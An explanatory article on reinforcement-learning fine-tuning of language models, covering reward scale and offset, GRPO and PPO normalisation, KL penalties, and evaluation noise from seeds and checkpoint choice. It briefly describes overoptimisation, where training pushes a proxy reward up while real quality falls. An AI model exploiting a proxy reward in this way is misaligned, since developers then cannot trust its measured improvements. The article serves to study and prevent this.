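# How reward design and small training budgets affect reinforcement-learning results in language tasks

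## How language models are trained on a reward, and how an improvement is reported

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses to prompts, a rule or a second model scores each response, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and, in most recipes, to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model that enters reinforcement learning is the starting model, and researchers measure any improvement against it.

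Papers report the improvement in points on a test. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced a training method of the same name and reported 50 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math questions. An earlier model from DeepSeek scored 47. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and DAPO needed half as many training steps. A reader would conclude that DAPO gained three points over DeepSeek's method.

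The DAPO run gave a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a deduction for very long responses. It had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The paper does not state how the team decided how long to train or which saved copy of the model to score. The three-point gap is less than one question on a 30-question test, so the team had the model answer the whole set 32 times and averaged the scores, which makes the gap about 29 answers out of 960. Training also depends on random numbers, so a second run of either method would have given a different result, and the paper reports no repeats. The team's own first attempt hints at how much such details can matter. With GRPO, a standard method, it reached 30 points from the same starting model, 17 short of DeepSeek's figure, and the team suspects that DeepSeek's report left out critical details of its training.

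The DAPO gain may well be real. Judging it takes some knowledge of what each of these choices does.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in the terms of reinforcement learning. The policy is the language model. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text it has written so far, and samples one token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the tokens are sampled, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The reward r(x, y), shortened below to r(y), is normally given once, after the last token.

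In early work, the reward was often an existing test metric. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), describes experiments from 2016 that trained small networks directly on BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in a human reference translation, and it marks down output that is too short. A good translation can therefore score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

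A learned reward comes from a model trained on human or AI preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They then fitted a reward model so that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ equals σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the model's score for a response and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters this formula, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. These models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in the training data about 70% of the time. The learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the better measure of quality (the gold reward) that the developers care about. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that in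 practice one can verify an improvement only on the estimated reward, which is weak evidence of a real improvement wherever the estimate is wrong.

For some tasks, a program can check the output directly by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and described it as the existing method with a verification function in place of the reward model. A checker can still misread an answer in an unexpected format. To reduce this risk, the DAPO team had a language model rewrite its training problems so that every answer was a whole number.

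### The policy-gradient update

Training tries to raise the expected reward E[r(y)], the average over all responses weighted by how likely the policy is to write them. Nobody can compute this average directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ possible responses of only ten tokens. The REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992, gets round the difficulty by sampling. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), the gradient of the expected reward becomes

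∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y)∇log π(y) = E[r(y)∇log π(y)].

The last expression is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so it is enough to draw a response, score it, and move the weights a small step along r(y)∇log π(y). ∇log π(y) is the direction in weight space that makes y more probable. The reward sets the size of the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

Taken literally, this rule makes every response with a positive reward more probable, including the poor ones. They lose ground only because better responses get a bigger push. The usual repair is to subtract a reward baseline b from the reward before the update. On average this changes nothing, provided b does not depend on the response that the policy happened to draw:

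E[b∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b∇Σ π(y) = b∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the weights are, so the extra term vanishes.

The baseline does change how much individual updates vary. Suppose a policy can give only two responses, A with reward 10 and B with reward 11, each with probability one half, and its single weight is the log-odds of A over B. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, drawing A moves the weight by +5 and drawing B moves it by −5.5 (times the step size). The average is −0.25, a small move towards B, but each update is at least twenty times as large and half of them go the wrong way. With a baseline of 10.5, both draws give exactly −0.25. A long run with large batches would average out the noise even without a baseline, but a short run with few samples may not, which is one reason small studies are sensitive to how the reward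 is treated. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Some methods also divide it by a standard deviation, which, unlike subtracting the baseline, changes the expected update.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) reduces the amount of sampling needed by using each batch of responses for several updates, whereas plain REINFORCE discards a batch after one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that doing this naively often produced destructively large changes to the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it, and maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. With that setting, the objective stops growing once ρ rises above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative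 advantage. This removes the incentive to change the probability further but does not bound the ratio itself, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes. In the 2017 paper's tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, 0.70 with clipping at 0.3, and −0.39 without clipping. PPO also needs a reward baseline, which it gets from a value model, another network that learns to predict the reward from the text so far.

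That value model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it and introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage of response i is (rᵢ − mean)/std, and every token in the response gets that value. If two of eight responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. (The mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition on b given above. Before the division, this only multiplies the expected update by 7/8 for a group of eight.) When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing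 from the prompt. DAPO, a modification of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones until the batch is full. The number of training steps in the comparison with DeepSeek therefore does not show how many responses each method had to generate.

### The penalty for drifting away

Training on a learned reward usually maximises more than the reward. The standard objective is

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

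where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the starting model, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and becomes very large when the policy favours text to which the reference model gives almost no probability. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward goes on rising while the real quality falls. A reward model has seen only a small sample of possible responses, mostly of the kind the starting model writes, and its scores are least trustworthy for text unlike them.

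The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, relative to the reward. The optimal policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If β = 0.04 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this policy multiplies the reference model's odds of any correct response over any wrong one by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A run of a few hundred updates normally ends long before reaching this policy, so its result depends on its length as well as on β.

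DAPO drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Two papers reporting a gain from reinforcement learning may therefore have maximised different objectives.

### From a training run to a reported gain

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Researchers estimate it by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the results. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and the two can differ widely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-mathematics problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The starting model's pass@1 on these problems was 0.235, but it solved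 all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Training made the model answer these problems correctly more often, but it could already produce correct answers before training.

The evaluation seed fixes the random numbers used to sample answers at test time, so changing it changes the score even though the model is the same. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the untrained Qwen3-1.7B answered each AIME 2024 question eight times under each of three evaluation seeds and scored 42.9, 43.8 and 47.5. That spread is wider than the three-point gap between DAPO and DeepSeek's model. DAPO's 32 answers per question should roughly halve this noise, which makes the gap more credible than it would be with eight answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, recommend at least ten evaluation runs.

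Sampling more answers at test time does not reduce the variation that comes from the training seed, which controls the randomness in a training run. In *DAGent* (2026), the seed sets the order of the training data and the initial values of the small add-on matrices that the run trains. Sampling during training is random too, and an early difference in the responses leads to different updates and then to different responses again. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, using three training seeds. With seed 42, which the main experiment used, the variant led on pass@1 by 8.6% to 7.6%. With the other two, it trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points. It led on pass@256 with all three seeds. A study that ran only seed 42 could therefore have reported a pass@1 gain that the other seeds contradict. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*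 (2026) states the assumption behind such reports, which is that "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y" supports a conclusion only if running A again would return x again.

A training run saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, along the way, and the reported result comes from one of them. Some teams fix the choice in advance, as *PRIOR* (2026) did by scoring the final checkpoint of every run. Others choose the checkpoint that does best on a separate validation set. If they choose the best of many on the test set itself, the reported result includes whatever luck that checkpoint had with the test questions. The training reward is a poor guide to which checkpoint is best. *DAPO* reports that the final reward on the training set often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few graphics processors,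 describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Small academic studies often train once, on one model, for a few hundred updates or fewer, mostly because training is expensive. *Learn from the Gap* (2026), which proposes a change to GRPO, states that its main experiments consist of a single run because of the high training cost. *PRIOR* did repeat its main comparison with three seeds, in runs of 32 updates. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) trained for 100 iterations, which took an average of 2 hours and 35 minutes per model on eight H100 processors, or about 21 processor-hours. At that rate, comparing two methods with five training seeds each would take about 207 processor-hours, before any tuning of β, the learning rate or the reward.

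## Reward scale, offset and normalisation

Researchers choose reward values fairly freely. Some give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, others give +1 and −1, and still others use raw scores from a reward model, which may average 5 on typical responses. The first two schemes express the same preferences, since doubling the first and subtracting 1 gives the second. Whether they also train the same model depends on how the update responds when rewards are multiplied by a factor or shifted by a constant.

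### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c makes the REINFORCE step r(y)∇log π(y) c times as long. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so scaling the reward by c has exactly the same effect as scaling the learning rate by c. PPO's policy objective also scales by c, because PPO clips the probability ratio, not the advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and that tiny ones can make them vanish. If rewards of 10 work better than rewards of 1 under plain gradient descent, the learning rate was probably too low.

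Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the factor cancels. Gradient clipping also removes differences in scale, but only among gradients longer than a set limit, often 1.0. It shrinks them to that length, so two such gradients that differ only by a factor become identical.

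The cancellation is incomplete, partly because of ε. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) sets ε to 10⁻⁵. In a model with a billion weights, a gradient of length 1 has a typical size of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per weight, and if the gradient is steady, this ε reduces each step by about a quarter. If the reward is made ten times smaller, the gradient per weight falls below ε and the step shrinks by a further factor of about three. With the common default of 10⁻⁸, the same change would barely affect the step size.

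Adam also adjusts to a new reward scale only gradually. With a common default setting, v, its running average of squared gradients, covers roughly the last thousand steps. That is longer than many small training runs, so a change of scale in the middle of a run still affects the size of the updates. Other parts of the training objective do not grow with the reward, so multiplying the reward alone changes its ratio to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. In PPO, the value model's predictions are also in units of reward. Huang and colleagues clipped changes in these predictions at 0.2, and scores ten times larger would make that limit ten times tighter relative to the scores.

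*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the optimiser matters. The study trained very small models (1.3 to 85 million parameters) on text puzzles in which GRPO had to reinforce an action that the starting model rarely tried. With AdamW, a run had an even chance of learning the action when the expected number of groups containing a success with it was about 35. Plain gradient descent needed two to three times as many such groups, an effect similar to that of lowering the learning rate. Removing gradient clipping made no detectable difference. The study did not vary the reward scale, so the evidence for the cancellation itself is the algebra.

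### Adding a constant

Adding the same constant to every reward changes the individual updates but not the expected update, because it is equivalent to changing the reward baseline. If the constant makes every reward positive, every update makes the sampled response more probable, even if it is the worst one.

These mistakes cancel over many draws, but the number of draws needed grows quickly with the constant. In the earlier example of two responses with rewards of 10 and 11, the average update is 0.25, but single updates have a standard deviation of 5.25. Averaging 441 draws reduces the standard deviation to the size of the average update. With rewards of 0 and 1, one draw is enough, while rewards of 100 and 101 require about 40,000. Noise from an offset can therefore dominate the updates in a small training run, even if it would average out in a large one.

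GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which exactly removes any constant added to every reward. PPO removes the constant only once its value model has learned to predict it. Any offset left in the advantages can change even the expected update when PPO reuses a batch, because the sign of the advantage determines which of PPO's clipping limits applies.

Training on only some of the generated responses can also reintroduce an offset by accident. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) studies a method that generates many responses and trains on a selection of them. Suppose 2 of 16 responses are correct and the method keeps those 2 and 2 wrong ones. If the mean of all 16 is subtracted, the four advantages before any division are 0.875, 0.875, −0.125 and −0.125, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting the mean of the four instead gives two advantages of 0.5 and two of −0.5, which add up to zero. In a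 test with a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the paper reports better performance when the mean and standard deviation came from the selected responses only.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's advantage, (rᵢ − mean)/std, stays the same if every reward r in a group becomes c·r + b, for any positive c and any b. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards separately, whereas Adam removes a scale factor shared by the whole batch. GRPO's advantages therefore have the same spread whether a prompt's responses vary a lot in quality or are nearly equal.

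If a reward model gives four responses the scores 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, the mean is 2.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce the same four advantages. Under the formula used to fit reward models, a gap of 3 between two responses means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time, while a gap of 0.03 means just under 51%. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so both sets of scores have the same effect on the policy update. The size of the gap does carry information, since Huang and colleagues found that their reward models agreed with human choices more often when the two scores were further apart.

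Small differences in reward can also be noise. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times. The sign of a response's advantage changed between scorings 18.6% of the time, or 11.8% when programs also checked explicit requirements such as word counts. When a group's responses are nearly tied, dividing their advantages to normalise them gives these sign changes as much weight as a clear difference in quality, although it does not cause them, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign.

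If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the group is correct, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The normalised reward is then √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one.

| Fraction correct, p | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average size of advantage, with division | Average size, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
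| 1/64 | 7.94 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1/8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The last two columns roughly measure how strongly a prompt affects the weights. With the division, a prompt solved once in 64 attempts has a quarter of the effect of one solved half the time. Without the division, it has about a sixteenth. The division therefore increases the relative effect of very hard and very easy prompts, although prompts of medium difficulty still have the largest effect.

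For large groups, the expected update for a prompt is ∇p, the gradient of its success rate, when rewards are not divided by their standard deviation. Dividing changes the update to ∇p/√(p(1−p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% then increases the objective about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. Papers report average accuracy, in which the two improvements count equally.

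### Does the division help or hurt?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this reweighting a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning usually normalises advantages over a whole batch, which scales them by the same factor for every prompt. Their method, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also divides by the length of each response, so each token of a long wrong answer counts for less than a token of a short wrong answer. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

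Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Removing the length term would be expected to shorten wrong answers, but the experiment removed the standard deviation term at the same time, so it doesn't show what the standard deviation contributed.

Several groups have since varied the normalisation alone, and in large-scale work on verifiable rewards it makes little difference. Mistral's report on its reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), compares normalising over a group, over a minibatch and not at all, and finds no significant difference in test performance or response-length growth. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports similar performance with division by the prompt's standard deviation, division by the batch's, and no division.

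There is also a theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, link the variance of a prompt's rewards to the local curvature of the objective, or how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Long steps are risky where the curvature is high, and dividing by the standard deviation shortens them. They prove that, under mild conditions, this converges faster than REINFORCE without normalisation. The gain depends on prompts differing in how much their rewards vary. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no statistically significant difference between the normalisation schemes.

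Dividing by the standard deviation does the clearest harm when the rewards stop varying. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems. On easy problems the rewards soon became nearly identical, and dividing by their shrinking standard deviation destabilised training. Subtracting the mean alone worked better. On hard problems the rewards stayed spread out and the two methods performed alike. The standard deviation in this test was calculated over the whole batch, so a larger sample does not remove the danger. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, normalising over the batch gives it an advantage of about −10. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), which gives different credit to different parts of a response, describes the same problem with near-zero standard deviations.

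Graded rewards seem to be more exposed than binary ones to problems caused by dividing by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* replaced this division with a fixed multiplier of 6, equivalent to dividing by a standard deviation of one sixth. In one comparison, training with the fixed multiplier improved faster and reached a higher peak. The comparison used a different judge from the main experiments, and the paper presents it only as a diagnostic.

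The effect of the division can also depend on model size. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.60 with the division and 0.85 without it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.86 and 0.84 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that normalising generally hurts, but the results for the larger model do not support this. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, dividing the advantage raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, even though it gives rare successes more weight. A strong KL penalty raised the number by a similar amount, but using both required about as many successful groups as using neither. Testing the division under only one penalty setting would have missed this interaction.

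A popular compromise is to subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues list this method in their survey, and Liu, Liu and colleagues found it better than dividing by the group's own standard deviation. Using the batch mean as well is riskier, because all responses to a hard prompt may then score below average, and training makes even the best of them less likely. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), a model learned to expand search queries and documents. Subtracting the group mean and applying a fixed scaling worked better there than either group or batch normalisation. On one type of search, the model trained with batch normalisation did worse than Qwen2.5-7B without this training.

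Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared reward scales and concluded that batch-level normalisation gives steadier improvement when the reward scale is large. This is puzzling because, if the scales differed only by a factor and a constant, normalisation would have cancelled both. In that case, the difference in results must have had another cause, perhaps variation between runs.

### Centring, whitening and clipping learned rewards

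PPO pipelines handled reward scale and offset before GRPO existed. Huang and colleagues documented the method when they reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four training seeds. After fitting each reward model, they shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

A shift is needed because retraining a reward model with another seed can move every score by more than the typical difference between two responses. On their validation data, the average score was 2.1 for the smallest reward model, 0.9 for the middle one and 4.8 for the largest, and the standard deviation of these averages across seeds was 0.9 to 2.4. The spread of the scores varied much less, staying between 1.4 and 1.9 for all three sizes.

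A value model or a group mean would absorb such a shift if the learned score were the only reward. But the summarisation recipe also gave a fixed −1 to any summary that failed to end properly, which is a punishment only if properly finished summaries score higher. Some may score lower even after centring. In one published example, the largest reward model gave −3.4 to a properly finished summary from a fine-tuned model. A policy trained against that reward model would have received a higher reward on that post for an unfinished summary than for this one.

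Reward whitening, an optional step inherited from earlier OpenAI code, rescales the rewards in each minibatch to a standard deviation of 1. The code subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and adds the mean back, which preserves the offset. A separate step whitens the advantages without restoring the mean.

Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. Most of the difference in overall preference was associated with length, so the overall rate alone would overstate any harm whitening does to quality.

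Clipping caps extreme scores so that a few outliers cannot dominate a batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which uses no value model and normalises over the whole batch, lists reward clipping and rescaling among its stabilising steps. Capping makes scale and offset matter again, because later normalisation cannot restore the differences the cap removed. With a cap of 5, raw scores of 6 and 9 become equal, and the policy no longer learns which response was better. The same cap would affect few of the smallest reward model's uncentred validation scores above, but nearly half of the largest model's, if they are spread evenly around their mean.

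### Adding several rewards together

Many training recipes add a correctness reward to smaller rewards for format, length or style. The weights don't reliably indicate how much each reward affects training, because only differences within a group produce advantages. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and brevity earns up to 0.01. When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, correctness determines nearly all of the advantage. When every answer is correct, only the brevity reward varies, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales its small differences up to the size that correctness differences would have, so brevity determines the whole update for that prompt.

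Some methods standardise each reward separately, add the weighted results and standardise the sum, as Wang and colleagues describe. The weights then reflect the relative influence of each reward, but standardising also amplifies noise in any reward that barely varies.

Combining rewards can improve results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compares rewards using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, prompts, training settings and budget. The starting model averaged 40.3 on three tests of instruction-following and writing. Training on a prompt-specific checklist raised this to 47.2, adding an overall quality score raised it to 47.8, and adding program checks raised it to 49.9. Training with an off-the-shelf learned reward model reached 44.2. Even with identical settings, the comparison may not be fair to every reward, because without division by the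 standard deviation, rewards with different spreads produce advantages of different sizes, and the best learning rate may differ between them.

A search-agent study from October 2026 shows how differently a weight can look depending on when one measures. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, trained a model to answer questions with a search engine and to review its own work. The total reward was

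R = r_final·αⁿ⁻¹ + λ·r_assess,

where n is the number of self-reviews, α below 1 discounts answers that needed many of them, and λ weights a reward for what the review achieved. That reward is 1 if the answer is correct afterwards, −0.1 if it was wrong and stays wrong, and −2 if the review spoils a correct answer. The team tried five settings:

| λ | α | Best validation score | Score at the end of training | Fall from best to end |
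|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 55.5 | 42.6 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

λ = 0.2 has the second-highest best score, less than a point behind the winner, but its final score is the lowest by nine points. Reporting only the best checkpoint would make λ seem to have little effect.

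Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to giving the review reward too little weight. The table has one pair of scores per setting and no measure of variation, so another seed might not have collapsed. Their ablation also does not fully fit the explanation, because they describe a version with the discount but no review reward, equivalent to λ = 0, as much less unstable than self-review alone.

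A higher weight λ shifted the balance between the two rewards. It also made the advantages larger, because the team had removed the division by the standard deviation. For example, if a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then with α = 0.8 and two reviews, the gap between repairing an answer and spoiling one is 0.8 + 3λ, which is 1.4 at λ = 0.2 and 3.2 at λ = 0.8.

### Checking for an effect of scale

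The direct test is to multiply the total reward by, for example, 0.1, 1 and 10, retune the learning rate each time, and compare the best result at each scale. The KL coefficient should change by the same factor to keep the balance between reward and penalty fixed. If the three results are similar, the scale affected training through step size, and an advantage seen at a single learning rate came from tuning. If they differ, likely causes are a cap on the reward, clipping in the value model or a large ε in Adam.

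Experiments on batch size show why retuning the learning rate matters. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that doubling a GRPO batch from 128 to 256 prompts at a fixed learning rate slowed learning per response. When the learning rate was scaled with the square root of the batch size, batches from 64 to 1,024 prompts followed nearly the same learning curve.

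Testing three reward scales at three learning rates each takes nine runs, or about 190 processor-hours at the 21 per run of the small study described earlier. Logging the advantages adds almost no computation. A mean far from zero, taken over the responses used in the update, suggests a leftover offset. Large advantages in groups with a tiny standard deviation suggest that normalisation is magnifying small differences in reward. With a learned reward, scoring a few hundred responses twice shows how many of those differences are noise. Recording the length of the gradient before clipping also helps. If it exceeds the limit at nearly every step, clipping is setting the step length, and a larger reward will make little difference.

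## The KL penalty: strength, estimation and placement

Multiplying the reward by ten while leaving β alone makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward, so a value of β means little without the reward's scale. The penalty's effect also depends on how the trainer estimates the divergence from sampled text and whether it puts that estimate in the reward or in the loss. One combination of estimator and placement has no effect on average, and another can push the policy away from the reference model.

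### Why only r/β matters

For a single prompt, training with a penalty maximises E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). To find the policy with the highest value, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. If this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

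E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the last divergence is zero, its minimum, which happens when π = π*. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the same solution and notes that Z is intractable because it sums over every possible response. Training therefore has to approach π* by gradient steps.

π* depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β. Suppose the reference model gives a worse answer with probability 0.9 and a better one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.45. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ and the probability is 0.9996. Keeping β at 0.5 and multiplying both rewards by five gives the same result. The same β of 0.5 can therefore leave the worse answer more likely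 or nearly eliminate it, depending on the reward scale. Among common reward schemes, rewards of +1 and −1 are twice as far apart as 1 and 0, so they need twice the β for the same optimum.

Below some value, making β smaller hardly changes the optimum. In the example, π* lies 0.41 nats from the reference at β = 0.5 and 2.30 nats at β = 0.1 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A policy that always gives the better answer lies log 10, or about 2.30 nats, from the reference, so β = 0.1 and β = 0.0001 have nearly the same optimum. When many responses are correct, π* approaches a policy that gives only correct responses, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, as β shrinks towards zero. At exactly zero, all policies that give only correct responses score equally, including one that always repeats the same response. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*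 (2026) points out that the objective then no longer refers to the starting model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible, the loss of abilities that the new training does not exercise.

A small β can still matter during training, particularly when responses are long, because the divergence is summed over every token in a response while the reward is given once. A drift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 800 nats over 8,000 tokens. At β = 0.001, this produces a penalty of 0.8, almost as large as the reward for a correct answer. The same per-token drift over a 200-token summary produces a penalty of only 0.02. Very little of an 800-nat drift can be necessary for correctness, since going from 10% correct to 100% requires only 2.3 nats per response. The rest is change in wording and style, which the penalty also applies to.

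GRPO divides the rewards by σ, the standard deviation within the group, but usually leaves the KL penalty undivided in the loss, so the penalty's effective strength varies by prompt. For one prompt, maximising E[r]/σ − β·KL is the same as maximising E[r] − βσ·KL, which makes the effective penalty coefficient βσ. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ is 0.5 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.12 for one that it solves once in 64 attempts, so the penalty is about four times as strong on the first prompt. This is only approximate, because σ changes as the policy improves and all prompts share the same model weights.

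The approximation fails completely when every response in a group earns the same reward. The advantages are then zero, so only the penalty contributes to the update, and it can only move the policy back towards the reference model. For a prompt solved 99% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before the division avoids the mismatch, because GRPO then divides both by the same number.

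The βσ effect may help explain why, in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a strong penalty and dividing by σ each hurt performance alone but not together. They set β = 1 as a deliberate stress test, whereas they give 0.04 as a common value. One success in a group of four gives σ = 0.43, and one in a group of 256 gives σ = 0.06, so the division weakened the penalty most where successes were rarest. This could explain why the penalty stopped hurting performance, but it does not explain why the division stopped hurting it too.

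### Early sweeps of the penalty

When OpenAI trained its first instruction-following models with PPO in 2022, its researchers varied β and had people rate the results. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. Those values are specific to that reward model's scale, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. At β = 0.02, a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e⁵⁰. The team also tested whether a stronger penalty would prevent the losses they had seen on standard language tests, such as reading comprehension. Even β = 2, a hundred times their default, did not prevent them, and it sharply lowered the reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better.

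Another early experiment measured the penalty's effect across repeated training runs. Researchers trained GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Instead of fixing β, they set a target for the divergence and adjusted β during training to keep near it. They trained five times at each target:

| Target KL | Sentiment score (mean ± standard deviation) | Perplexity |
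|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 ± 0.006 | 32.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 |

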